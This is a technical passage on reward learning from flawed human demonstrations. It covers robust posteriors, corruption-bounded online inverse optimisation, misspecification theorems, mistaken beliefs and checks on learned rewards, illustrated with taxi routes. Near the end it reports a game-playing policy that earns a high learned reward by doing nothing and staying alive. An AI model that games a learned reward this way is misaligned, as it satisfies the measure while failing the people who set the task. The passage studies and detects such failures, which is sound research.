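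However, the method does not help when the data consist of a single repeated choice between two actions. A gap of 1.34 fits the contaminated share of 79.3% perfectly, so the posterior concentrates at 1.34 for every λ. The loss can discount an anomaly only if the anomaly is improbable under the reward that explains the other data.

Suppose instead that the program infers the cost of a minute from two junctions that drivers pass equally often. The wrong road adds two minutes at one junction and ten at the other. The true cost is 1 per minute, β is 1, and 10% of decisions at both junctions always show the wrong road. With plenty of data, the posterior settles on these values:

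| λ | Inferred cost of a minute |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary posterior) | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.66 |

A normal driver would almost never accept a ten-minute delay, so a high λ nearly eliminates the influence of ten-minute errors. Two-minute errors look ordinary and keep most of their influence. The estimate therefore can't exceed 0.67, the value the program would infer from the two-minute junction alone, however large λ is.

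Robust estimators are also somewhat less precise on clean data. In an example about product lifetimes, *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) reports efficiencies relative to maximum likelihood of at least 0.996 at λ = 0.2, 0.966 at 0.6 and 0.916 at 1. At λ = 1, the method therefore needs up to 9% more data to match the precision of maximum likelihood.

Applying the loss to whole trips instead of single decisions makes it more robust but requires more data and computation. Suppose each trip has ten decisions with a gap of 2, and 10% of trips contain only wrong decisions. With λ = 0.5, a loss on single decisions estimates the gap as 1.34, while a loss on whole trips estimates it as about 1.92. But on clean data, the whole-trip loss needs about 60% more trips than maximum likelihood. It also requires a sum over all possible trips. In maximum entropy IRL this sum equals Z((1 + λ)w)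 / Z(w)^(1+λ), so a program that can compute Z can compute it too.

Nobody appears to have tested density power posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning. The closest statistical work includes *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016), which applies the density power divergence to logistic regression. The Boltzmann model is a logistic regression when there are two actions and the action values are weighted sums of known features. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concerns limited data rather than contaminated demonstrations, and its robustness comes from a prior that favours an accurate model of the environment.

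In *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied a generalised posterior to a related problem, reconstructing images from partly corrupted measurements. They call a posterior outlier-robust if no change to the measurements, however large, can move it by more than a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their method achieves this for linear problems by giving less weight to measurements that fit badly.

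Anyone who tries these posteriors in IRL will have to interpret their width carefully. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that a posterior built on a loss is a decision rule and does not necessarily describe anyone's beliefs. Doubling ω, for example, narrows the posterior without any new evidence. Sonobe and colleagues avoid choosing ω by repeatedly reweighting the observations at random and minimising the loss each time. But their method makes it hard to use prior information, which matters in IRL because many rewards fit the same behaviour.

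### A budget for the total corruption

A user might be able to limit the total harm from bad demonstrations without knowing how often they occur. Online inverse optimisation has guarantees of this kind. For example, a program receives the available routes before each trip, recommends one, and then observes which route the driver took. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of route features, with hidden weights. Regret is the driver's total reward for the chosen routes minus the total for the recommended routes.

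In September 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* that an efficient algorithm can keep regret below a fixed limit, however many trips there are. When the driver takes a different route from the one recommended, the algorithm moves its estimated weights towards the features of the driver's route and away from those of its own. It takes smaller steps in directions it has already explored. Cogentic, an AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result from a single prompt.

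The version for corrupted choices has the bound

regret ≤ 14dR + 6C

Here d is the number of features, R is the largest possible length of the hidden weight vector, and C is the corruption budget, which limits the total amount by which the recorded choices can fall short of the program's recommendations. A bad choice doesn't count toward this total if the recommendation was no better. Cai and colleagues state the bound for an equivalent geometric problem, and translating it to recommendations changes only the constants.

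With 22 features and R = 1, the first term is 308. Fifty forged trips add a fixed amount, which becomes negligible per trip as more honest trips arrive. But if 10% of trips are always bad and each uses 0.5 of the budget on average, C is 500 after 10,000 trips. The bound is then 3,308, or 0.33 per trip. It never falls below 0.30 per trip, so a constant contamination rate causes lasting harm here too.

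The user also has to set an upper limit on C in advance. If the true corruption exceeds that limit, bad choices can push the estimate so far that the remaining steps are too small to bring it back. The program may then lose reward on every later trip, even if every later choice is honest. The bound also leaves out regret from the corrupted rounds.

Two earlier results measure suboptimality differently. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) bounds the total shortfall against the best available choices by a multiple of d plus the demonstrator's total suboptimality. A hundred mistakes with a suboptimality of 0.01 each therefore affect the bound about as much as one with a suboptimality of 1. The method chooses actions by a weighted vote among many candidate rewards. It usually requires a great deal of computation and does not estimate the true reward.

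Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, obtained a bound that grows only with the square root of the demonstrator's total suboptimality, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm doesn't need to know that total. But the bound applies when the recommendations are compared with what the demonstrator actually did. Comparing them with the best choices requires adding the total suboptimality to the bound, which then grows in proportion to it. Sakaue and colleagues explain that some such loss is unavoidable because a demonstrator who always chooses the same uninformative action reveals nothing about the objective.

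### Guarantees about rewards and guarantees about behaviour

| Result | What it limits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The learned policy's distance from the expert's, and its loss of return | A known limit on ε, below one half; the candidate policies include the expert's |
| Rohatgi and colleagues, ρ-estimator | The learned policy's distance from the demonstrator's | A candidate policy is close to the demonstrator's; unlimited computation |
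| Density power loss | The influence of one observation on the reward weights | A suitable behavioural model; given situations |
| Dewasurendra | Total shortfall against the best choices | The true reward belongs to a known, limited class; small total suboptimality |
| Sakaue and colleagues | Total shortfall against the demonstrator's actual choices | A linear reward |
| Cai and colleagues | Total shortfall on uncorrupted rounds | A linear reward; a known limit on total corruption |

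Only the density power loss offers any protection for the estimated reward, and it limits the influence of each observation without ensuring that the estimate is correct. The algorithms of Sakaue and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues also maintain estimated weights, but their guarantees cover only the resulting recommendations. If the bridge is three minutes faster than the tunnel on every trip and the routes are otherwise identical, any positive penalty per minute leads to the right recommendation. A planner that later uses the estimated penalty to weigh those minutes against a toll could still make a badly wrong choice.

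## When the errors are systematic rather than rare

Methods for resisting anomalies require either that most of the data is sound or that someone can identify the sound data. A bias that nearly everyone shares can make both conditions fail, because people who have it make the same mistakes and may not notice them.

### A mistake that most drivers share

Suppose the bridge takes 12 minutes and the tunnel 15, but 95% of drivers believe the bridge takes 17. Each minute lowers the reward by 1, and β is 1. The misinformed drivers take the bridge on 12% of trips, and the few who know the true times take it on 95%. A program that models every driver as knowing the true times will infer that the majority dislike the bridge by the equivalent of five minutes.

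Reliability weights make this problem worse. An informed driver might cross the bridge on nine trips out of ten. If the program has fitted its reward to the majority and gives each driver a 10% prior chance of choosing at random, it calculates odds of about 25,000 to 1 in favor of this driver choosing at random. As a result, the driver with the most accurate beliefs has almost no influence on the reward.

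Medians and trimmed averages also follow the majority. The misinformed drivers' choices are far from optimal, so 95% of the data is contaminated, and no robust estimator works beyond 50% without outside information. The quality of the fit doesn't reveal the error either, because a dislike of the bridge explains the majority's choices perfectly. More recordings only concentrate the posterior further on the wrong reward.

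Correcting for systematic errors requires a better behavioural model, one that accounts for false beliefs or whatever other source of error the demonstrators share. But Hong, Bhatia and Dragan note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that accurate models of human behaviour remain an open research topic after decades of work. It therefore matters how much error in the model reward learning can tolerate.

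### What it means for a behavioural model to be robust

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function f that turns a reward into a policy. The demonstrator's real behaviour comes from another function g. If the true reward is R*, the program observes the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward R̂ that its own model would turn into the same policy:

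f(R̂) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if, for any R*, every R̂ that satisfies this equation is close enough to R*. The definition also requires the inferred reward to be close enough to R* when f is the correct model, and it excludes any g that produces behaviour that is impossible under f.

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate use two standards for "close enough". The stricter one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order. The weaker one only requires them to have the same optimal policies. Neither distinguishes a small error from a large one, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace them with a distance between rewards. To calculate it:

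1. Strip each reward of anything that can't affect the ranking of policies, namely potential shaping and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action.
2. Rescale what remains of each reward to the same length.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. A reward that makes every policy equally good is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't, so a program that learned nothing would score 0.5. Skalse and Abate use this measure because a small distance guarantees that a planner optimising the learned reward loses only a small share of the difference between the best and worst policies. A large distance means that, for some pair of policies, using the learned reward to choose between them would lead to a much worse result.

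### A wrong β, and when contamination resembles one

The Boltzmann model meets even the stricter standard when β is wrong, because the error only rescales the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no other error in the behavioural model always preserves the ranking. The result requires β to be the same in every state, so it does not cover drivers who are careful everywhere except at one confusing interchange.

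Under the weaker standard, which only requires the learned reward to have the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more misspecification. It meets this standard as long as the best action in each state is also the most frequent one, whatever the other frequencies are. The program gives the most frequent action the highest value, so it identifies the best action even if it gets every difference between action values wrong. By contrast, a model that assumes strictly optimal behavior isn't robust to any misspecification.

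These results show when contamination has the same effect as a lower β, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The table shows the inferred gap divided by the true gap in the two-action example, with β = 1 and 10% contamination. If contamination only lowered β, all the numbers in a column would be equal.

| True gap | Anomalies are random choices | Anomalies always show the worse action |
|---|---|---|
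| 0.2 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Random choices have roughly the same effect as a β of 0.84 to 0.90 when all the gaps are 2 or less. If the data also include a gap of 10, no single β fits, and a planner that adds up rewards can make the wrong choice. But with random choices, the best action remains the most frequent at any contamination rate below 100%, so the optimal policy can still be recovered.

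When anomalous demonstrations tend to repeat the same error, that error can become the most frequent action in some states. This depends on the contamination rate in each state, which can be much higher than the overall rate. Lost drivers might make 10% of all trips but most of the trips down a particular side street. If they tend to make the same wrong turn at the end of it, the program will learn that the turn is correct.

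Skalse and Abate assume that the program has unlimited data and therefore the whole policy. The program must also be able to fit that policy exactly, which is often impossible when the reward has only a few weights. A distortion at one junction can then affect the reward inferred at another.

### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

A program also has to assume a discount factor γ and the dynamics of the environment (where each action leads). Skalse and Abate prove that if either is wrong, however slightly, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. In the worst case, the learned reward is then no closer to the truth than a reward under which all policies are equally good.

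Suppose a driver can go to the station directly or through the market. Take any reward function, add 990 to the reward for entering the market and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step. At γ = 0.99 the changes cancel, because 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so a program that assumes this γ can't determine from the driver's choices whether the reward includes them. At γ = 0.98 they add 990 − 980 = 10 to the discounted total for the market route. If the driver's true γ is 0.98 and the program happens to learn the altered reward, a planner that uses the true γ may send people through the market only because of this extra 10.

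The theorem shows what can happen when nothing limits the reward. The error in γ can then be arbitrarily small, because the added amounts can be arbitrarily large. If the additions were about 3 instead of 1,000, the same error would shift the value of the market route by only 0.03.

Ordinary rewards can still be misestimated when delays are long. Suppose a driver with γ = 0.98 turns down a detour that gives a reward of −2 now and 10 after 100 steps. To this driver, the later reward is worth only 1.3. A program that uses γ = 0.99 would calculate its value as 3.7, so it would infer from the refusal that the reward is less than about 5.5.

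Errors of this size are likely in practice. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Many behavioural studies also find that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are more impatient about short delays than about long ones, so no single γ describes them.

Skalse and Abate illustrate errors in the dynamics with a grid that has a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right is equally likely to move directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives 1 for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If moves to the left have the same rewards with opposite signs, the agent behaves identically under both. But on a floor that isn't slippery, where diagonal moves never happen, the agent goes right under the first reward and left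 under the second.

This example also depends on an unusual reward, since few people care whether they moved straight or diagonally. A program that ignores the difference could not learn that reward. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards a program can learn might avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must remain among those allowed.

### Small changes in the observed behaviour

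The third theorem covers any error that changes the observed policy only slightly. A behavioural model is continuous if a small change in the reward produces a small change in the policy, which is true of the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model can guarantee a distance below 1, however small the change in the policy. In the worst case, the learned reward ranks policies in almost the reverse of the correct order.

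In the two-action example, 10% contamination reduced a gap of 2 to 1.34 and left the ranking correct. This is consistent with the theorem, because the example fixes the true gap, while the theorem has to hold for every possible reward, including those with much smaller gaps. With a gap of 0.02 and β = 1, the driver picks the better road 50.5% of the time. With a gap of −0.02, the driver picks that same road 49.5% of the time, so a change of one percentage point in behaviour is enough to turn one reward into its opposite. With a gap of 2, the share would have to fall by 38 points, from 88% to 50%, before the ranking changed.

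Excluding rewards that are close to zero doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can contain very large numbers that cancel out through potential shaping, leaving only a tiny part that affects behaviour. Ruling out such cases requires assuming that the differences between policies are large.

Whether a reversed ranking matters depends on why the gap looks small. If the driver hardly cares which road to take, choosing the wrong one does almost no harm. The reversed ranking still gets the largest possible distance, because the distance rescales both rewards before comparing them. But a driver with a β of 0.01 and a gap of 2 minutes also takes the better road 50.5% of the time, and each wrong choice wastes two minutes. Nobody can tell from the recordings alone which of the two drivers made them.

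The worst case therefore matters most for very unreliable demonstrators. Even without misspecification, a program would need about 38,000 decisions for a 95% interval around a share of 50.5% to typically exclude 50%. Random errors in smaller datasets are large enough to reverse the ranking.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of rewards is enough to violate their definition, even if a model works well for most others. They suggest asking instead whether the error is small with high probability, given a distribution over the rewards people are likely to have. That question would be more useful in the taxi driver case, but answering it requires first specifying which rewards are likely.

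### A more favourable result

Hong and colleagues also find that small, carefully chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under further assumptions, they prove that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the behavioural model, so improving the model tightens the bound. They also derive bounds for demonstrators who are wrong about the dynamics or use a different discount factor.

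The proof assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best and that the likelihood is strongly log-concave, meaning its logarithm curves downwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Without this curvature, the likelihood could be nearly flat around its peak, and a slight change in the data could move the peak a long way.

In the two-action example with β = 1, if the share of good decisions falls by one percentage point, an inferred gap of 2 drops to 1.91, while a gap of 10 drops to 4.6. The larger gap drops more because the curve of the share of good decisions against the gap is about 2,300 times flatter at 10 than at 2. The assumption therefore holds if the gaps have a known upper limit, but the bound becomes very loose if that limit is high.

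Skalse and Abate raise three objections:

- Hong and colleagues measure the error by the plain distance between the numbers in the two rewards. This distance can be large between rewards that rank all policies identically, and tiny between rewards that rank them in opposite orders.
- In most real problems, many rewards fit the data equally well.
- Hong and colleagues do not establish whether strong log-concavity holds in typical problems.

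The objection about uniqueness largely explains why the two papers reach such different conclusions about discount factors and dynamics. Skalse and Abate's examples all use rewards that the program can't tell apart, such as those with and without the extra 990 and −1,000, and no such pair exists if only one reward fits.

A user can often make the inferred reward unique by restricting it to a few features. For example, a reward that is a weighted sum of miles on each type of road cannot include large amounts that cancel at the market. But this only helps if the features cover what drivers care about. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to improve the behavioural model when the set of possible rewards is small and trustworthy. Chan and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion, since wrong models of human bias caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate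 models reduced them.

### Can a program learn the biases too?

A program could try to learn people's biases and goals together instead of assuming a behavioural model. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that observing behaviour isn't enough to tell the two apart, even with a preference for simple explanations.

Any behaviour has many explanations that combine a goal with a way of pursuing it. For example, a driver with a gap of 2 in favour of the bridge and a β of 1 behaves exactly like a driver with a gap of 2 in favour of the tunnel and a β of −1, who tends to choose the route they value less. More data can't distinguish the two, because both predict the same choices in every situation.

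One might hope that the sensible explanation is simpler. To test this, take the shortest computer program that describes any combination of goals and biases that fits the behaviour. Running it produces the behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into each of these explanations:

- The driver is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what the recordings show.
- The driver is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite.
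- The driver wants nothing and simply follows a fixed rule.

Each of these explanations is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest possible one, so the sensible explanation can't be much simpler than these. It may well be longer, because it has to describe the driver's goals and biases separately. Skalse and Abate call the other explanations degenerate solutions, which fit the data without solving the problem.

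One reply is that this argument doesn't show that the sensible explanation is longer than the others. It could be a few lines shorter or longer, and a strong enough preference for simplicity might then clearly favor one explanation. However, the size of the difference depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, so someone would have to justify the choice of language.

Another reply is to make assumptions beyond simplicity. Requiring β to be positive rules out the driver who wants the opposite, and requiring the reward to depend on time and road type rules out the one who wants to do exactly what the recordings show. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can solve the problem, but argue that the assumptions can't come from the observed behaviour.

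A program could also learn people's biases from tasks where their goals are already known. If drivers in a timed race keep avoiding the bridge, they probably misjudge how long it takes. The program could then account for this when interpreting their ordinary trips, provided people make the same mistakes in both settings. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested methods that learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties with this approach.

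The impossibility result therefore rules out a fully automatic method but not one that relies on outside knowledge about people. That knowledge can be specific, such as which options people had or how accurate their beliefs were.

### Options the demonstrator didn't have

A choice is evidence about the alternatives the person rejected, so a program can go wrong if it uses the wrong set of alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because it has flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

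They tested such errors in four simulated grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best path from a limited set, and the robot inferred how much the person disliked lava and long paths. The table shows the robot's average loss of reward compared with a robot that knew which paths the person could choose. The "best path" is the best one in either set.

| Could the person choose the best path? | The robot's assumed set, compared with the real one | Average loss |
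|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some paths missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Extra paths | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Extra paths | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

When the person could choose the best path, the robot's mistake about which paths were available made little difference on average, and extra paths helped slightly. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would make the same choice from the real set of options as from the set the robot assumes, swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain. The average loss is therefore zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

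The large average in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, with a maximum loss of 24.7. These can occur when the person's choice is the worst path in the robot's assumed set. For example, suppose a driver knows only a 15-minute tunnel and a 20-minute ferry, and takes the tunnel because it is faster. If the robot assumes the options were the tunnel, a 12-minute bridge and a 10-minute motorway, then the driver appears to have chosen the slowest route, and the robot infers a strong preference for long trips.

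Adding the ferry to the program's list greatly reduces the error. With all four routes, the reward that best fits this one trip gives only about 0.05 per extra minute, which is close to indifference. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming that people had more options rather than fewer. This protects against the extreme cases, but in the table, extra options still cause some loss when the person couldn't choose the best path.

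The random sets of paths are not a realistic model of what people overlook, so the averages are weak evidence of how often each error occurs. One other test used a more natural bias, in which the person assumed that every path had to end at the goal. The best path avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so the person demonstrated a long path through some lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered the better path and rejected it, and lost 0.666 as a result.

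Some errors of this kind are easy to detect. If a person does something outside the assumed set of options, the set must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on safe behaviour. It is harder to notice when the set contains options the person never considered. A taxi company could check for these by asking drivers which routes they know, or by looking for roads a driver has never used.

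### Demonstrators with mistaken beliefs

The drivers who think the bridge takes 17 minutes know that it exists but are wrong about where it gets them, or how fast. Wei, Zeng and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the demonstrator's beliefs about the environment together with the reward. If M stands for those beliefs, the posterior is

P(R, M | D) ∝ ∏ P(a | s, R, M) · ∏ M(s′ | s, a)^λ

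The first product is the probability of the recorded actions for someone with reward R and beliefs M. The second is the probability, under M, of what happened next. The parameter λ sets how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are expected to be. At λ = 0 the demonstrator may believe anything, while a large λ forces the beliefs to match the recorded outcomes.

The program needs this prior because false beliefs and unusual tastes can lead to the same behaviour. The misinformed drivers' choices are consistent with believing that the bridge takes 17 minutes and having nothing against it, or with knowing that it takes 12 and disliking it by the equivalent of 5 minutes. Any belief and dislike that add up to 17 minutes predict the same choices. Wei and colleagues say that their prior reduces this ambiguity "to some extent".

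They tested λ in a five-by-five grid, using 100 demonstrations by an expert who travelled from one corner to the opposite one. They scaled the inferred reward to add up to 1; the true reward was entirely at the goal. The goal received only 0.21 of the inferred reward at λ = 0.001, compared with 0.43 at λ = 0.5 and 0.41 at λ = 10. At λ = 0.001, the program also attributed to the expert a belief in diagonal shortcuts towards the goal, which the grid didn't allow, and so explained the expert's behaviour partly by optimism instead of by the reward.

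A high λ worked well because the expert's beliefs were accurate. For the misinformed taxi drivers, a high λ would again produce the conclusion that they dislike the bridge, while a low one would leave it unclear whether they do. The right value depends on how well the demonstrators know the environment, which the user has to find out some other way. Wei and colleagues leave suboptimal and biased demonstrators to future work, so their experiments don't show whether the method can recover false beliefs.

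New information can distinguish a mistaken belief from a preference. If the taxi company starts displaying live travel times, drivers who avoided the bridge because they thought it was slow should start using it, while drivers who dislike it will still avoid it. Comparing recordings from before and after the change would show how much of the apparent dislike came from the mistaken belief.

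## Checking the reward and acting on what remains uncertain

A learned reward can fit the recordings well and still be wrong. Before using one in a planner, the user can run five checks, each of which catches errors that others miss.

### Predicting trusted demonstrations

Before fitting, the user sets aside some trips, ideally ones that someone has verified, and later measures how probable the drivers' choices on those trips are under the learned reward. A reward that reflects the quirks of a few drivers will predict the held-out trips worse than the trips it was fitted to.

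If the trips set aside for testing are as contaminated as the rest, the wrong reward scores higher on the test. In the two-action example with β = 1, a true gap of 2 and 10% contamination, the program infers a gap of 1.34. The true gap has the higher average log-probability on clean test decisions, by 0.027 per decision, but the inferred gap is ahead by 0.031 on decisions with the same 10% contamination. The two score equally when about 4.6% of the test decisions are contaminated.

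Even with clean decisions, the true gap's lead typically exceeds twice its standard error only after about 240 decisions. A handful of trusted trips can reveal a reversed preference but not an error of this size. The user also has to choose the trusted trips for reasons unrelated to the learned reward, because picking trips that score well under it would make the test circular.

A learned reward can predict well and still lead to bad behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), rewards learned from comparisons between trajectories predicted new comparisons about as accurately as the ones used in training, but policies trained on those rewards did very badly under the true reward. Conversely, agents trained with two methods in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* played Pong about equally well, although the log-likelihood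 of held-out expert actions was −2.1 for one method and −12.4 for the other.

### Simulating behaviour and comparing it with the data

For the next check, the program draws rewards from the posterior, generates trips from the same starting points as the recorded trips, and compares the generated trips with the recorded ones. The comparison should include quantities that the fit did not already match.

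In the earlier example, 10% of drivers choose at random and the others have a gap of 2. A model without random drivers infers a gap of 1.68 and matches the overall share of wrong choices. But if each trip contains ten such choices, the model predicts five or more wrong choices in about 12 of every 1,000 trips, while the recordings show that many in about 66 of every 1,000.

This check misses any error that leaves no mismatch between the model and the data, such as a false belief that most drivers share.

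Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, note that such checks are too lenient when they reuse the data used to fit the model, and propose fitting a second distribution over the model's parameters so that its averaged predictions match the data. If the model is right, this distribution and the ordinary posterior should narrow to the same answer. If the model is wrong, the second distribution usually stays spread out, because a mixture of parameter values explains the data better than any single value.

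In a seismology case study, the comparison distinguished a correct model from models with misplaced sensors. Applying it to whole trips might show that no single reward explains all the drivers' behavior, but it would not show which drivers to trust.

### Refitting without the suspects

Removing a few suspicious trips and refitting shows whether they determine the result. In the example with random drivers, deleting every trip with at least four wrong choices raises the inferred gap from 1.68 to 2.04, close to the true value.

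But deletion also removes ordinary mistakes. If every driver were normal with a true gap of 1.68, the same rule would raise the estimate to 1.81. The user should therefore simulate clean data from the fitted model, apply the same rule, and compare the change in the estimate with the change on the real data. A rise of 0.36 where clean data would give 0.13 is evidence of anomalies.

If deleting the suspected trips hardly changes the estimate, that is only weak evidence that the data are clean, because masking can keep the worst trips from being detected. If the estimate changes a lot, either fit could still be right, because the deleted trips may be unusual but correct.

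### Varying β and the contamination rate

The user rarely knows β or the contamination rate ε, so the next step is to refit with several values of each and see whether the planner's choice changes. Take the earlier choice between one level crossing, which really adds ten minutes, and four narrow streets, which add two each. In the data, 10% of decisions always show the worse action, and β is 1. Correcting for different assumed contamination rates gives these delays:

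| Assumed contamination | Inferred delay at the crossing | Inferred delay on four streets | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | 5.4 | Crossing |
| 5% | 2.9 | 6.5 | Crossing |
| 9% | 4.5 | 7.6 | Crossing |
| 10% | 10.0 | 8.0 | Streets |

Someone who tried only the first three rates would conclude that the choice doesn't depend on ε, so the range has to extend to the highest rate consistent with the data. Here that rate is just over 10%, because almost 90% of the recorded decisions avoid the crossing.

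Changing β alone mostly rescales the reward, but rescaling can still change how much a delay counts against a known toll. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports a test in which the assumed β was often wrong. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less rational than they really were. With more demonstrations, an accurate β mattered more, but a slightly low value was still safer than a slightly high one.

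### Watching a policy in new situations

The last check is to train a new policy on the learned reward and watch what it does in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, such as when the bridge is closed. This is necessary because, as *IR³* (2026) explains, a reconstructed reward can match the true one on average yet differ in the places that most influence training. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards can fail when reused to train a policy from scratch.

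*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) points out that earlier IRL work often didn't validate the inferred reward directly. The paper validates its own by training separate agents on it and measuring their success under the true reward. Someone who needs IRL usually doesn't know the true reward, so a person has to judge the agents' behaviour instead. That person can easily spot a taxi that circles the block, but will find it harder to notice one that accepts delays slightly too readily.

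*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses the posterior to decide which parts of the policy's behaviour to inspect. It separates the uncertainty in a prediction that would remain even if the reward were known from the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the plausible rewards. If half of the sampled rewards strongly favour a ferry and half strongly oppose it, the disagreement is high and someone should check what the policy does near the ferry. If all the sampled rewards are wrong in the same way, the disagreement is low and this method doesn't reveal the error.

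Bou and colleagues also update the posterior in batches and treat any widening as a sign of conflict or misspecification. However, with their Gaussian prior and logistic likelihood, a correctly fitted posterior can't widen, because each batch adds precision even if it contradicts the previous one. Fitting the batches separately and comparing the results would be a better test.

### Average return or worst outcomes

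The checks may leave several plausible rewards, and the planner still has to choose one policy. Planning with the posterior mean reward maximises the average return, but that average can hide a small chance of a very bad result. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced a method called BROIL that weighs both. It chooses the policy π that maximises

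λ · E[ρ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ρ(π, R)]

Here ρ(π, R) is the policy's expected return if R is the true reward, and R is drawn from the posterior. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior. The objective is the overall average return when λ = 1 and the CVaR when λ = 0.

Suppose three rewards remain plausible:

- Reward A, with probability 80%, counts only minutes. The bridge scores −12 and the tunnel −15.
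- Reward B, with probability 10%, includes a strong dislike of the bridge, which scores −30. The tunnel scores −15.
- Reward C, with probability 10%, includes a strong dislike of the tunnel, which scores −27. The bridge scores −12.

With α = 0.9, CVaR is the average over the worst 10% of the posterior.

| Policy | Average return | Worst 10% | Objective at λ = 0.9 | Objective at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
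| Always the bridge | −13.8 | −30 | −15.4 | −21.9 |
| Always the tunnel | −16.2 | −27 | −17.3 | −21.6 |
| Bridge on 40% of trips | −15.2 | −21 | −15.8 | −18.1 |

At λ = 0.9 the planner always takes the bridge. At λ = 0.5 it mixes the routes, because then not every trip is bad, whether B or C is true. The mixture limits the average loss over many trips, but if B is true, the passengers who cross the bridge still get −30.

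BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming. The main unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and CVaR fits into the program because it equals the maximum over σ of

σ − E[max(0, σ − ρ(π, R))] / (1 − α)

In Brown and colleagues' tests, this took a few hundred seconds on a laptop for problems with thousands of states.

Whether a plan is cautious depends on how one measures a bad outcome. In one BROIL experiment, the demonstrator had crossed only white cells of a grid, so the penalty for red cells was uncertain. The planner had to start in a corner where a shortcut led through red. When BROIL measured return relative to the demonstrator's and considered only the worst cases, it avoided red completely. When it measured plain return, it took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a high penalty and the detour crossed more of them.

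### Bayesian REX and its performance bounds

A user who already has a policy may want to know how badly it could do. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with Bayesian REX, a Bayesian version of T-REX. It infers a posterior over rewards from ranked demonstrations, so it doesn't have to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. It generated 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours per sample for the Atari video games tested in the paper.

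The reward is a weighted sum of features that a neural network has learned in advance. This makes the bound easy to compute:

1. Run the policy and measure its average feature counts.
2. Multiply these counts by the weights in each posterior sample, which gives one predicted return per sample.
3. Sort the predicted returns and take the 5th percentile as a 95% lower bound.

In the shooting game Beam Rider, the bound exposed a policy that did nothing. The learned reward gave this policy a higher average predicted return than any of four policies trained to play, 102.5 against at most 57.6, apparently because the policy stayed alive until the game timed out. It actually scored zero, and its lower bound was −1,557, while the trained policies' bounds were all positive. The predicted returns are in arbitrary units, so they can rank policies but don't predict scores.

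The bounds were misleading in Breakout, where the player uses a ball to break bricks. A policy that never released the ball had a lower bound of 1.0, while one that scored 401 had a lower bound of −370. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the posterior contained little information about play this skilled. Brown and colleagues then added one run of each policy to the rankings, with the good one at the top and the idle one at the bottom. The good policy's bound rose to 289, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

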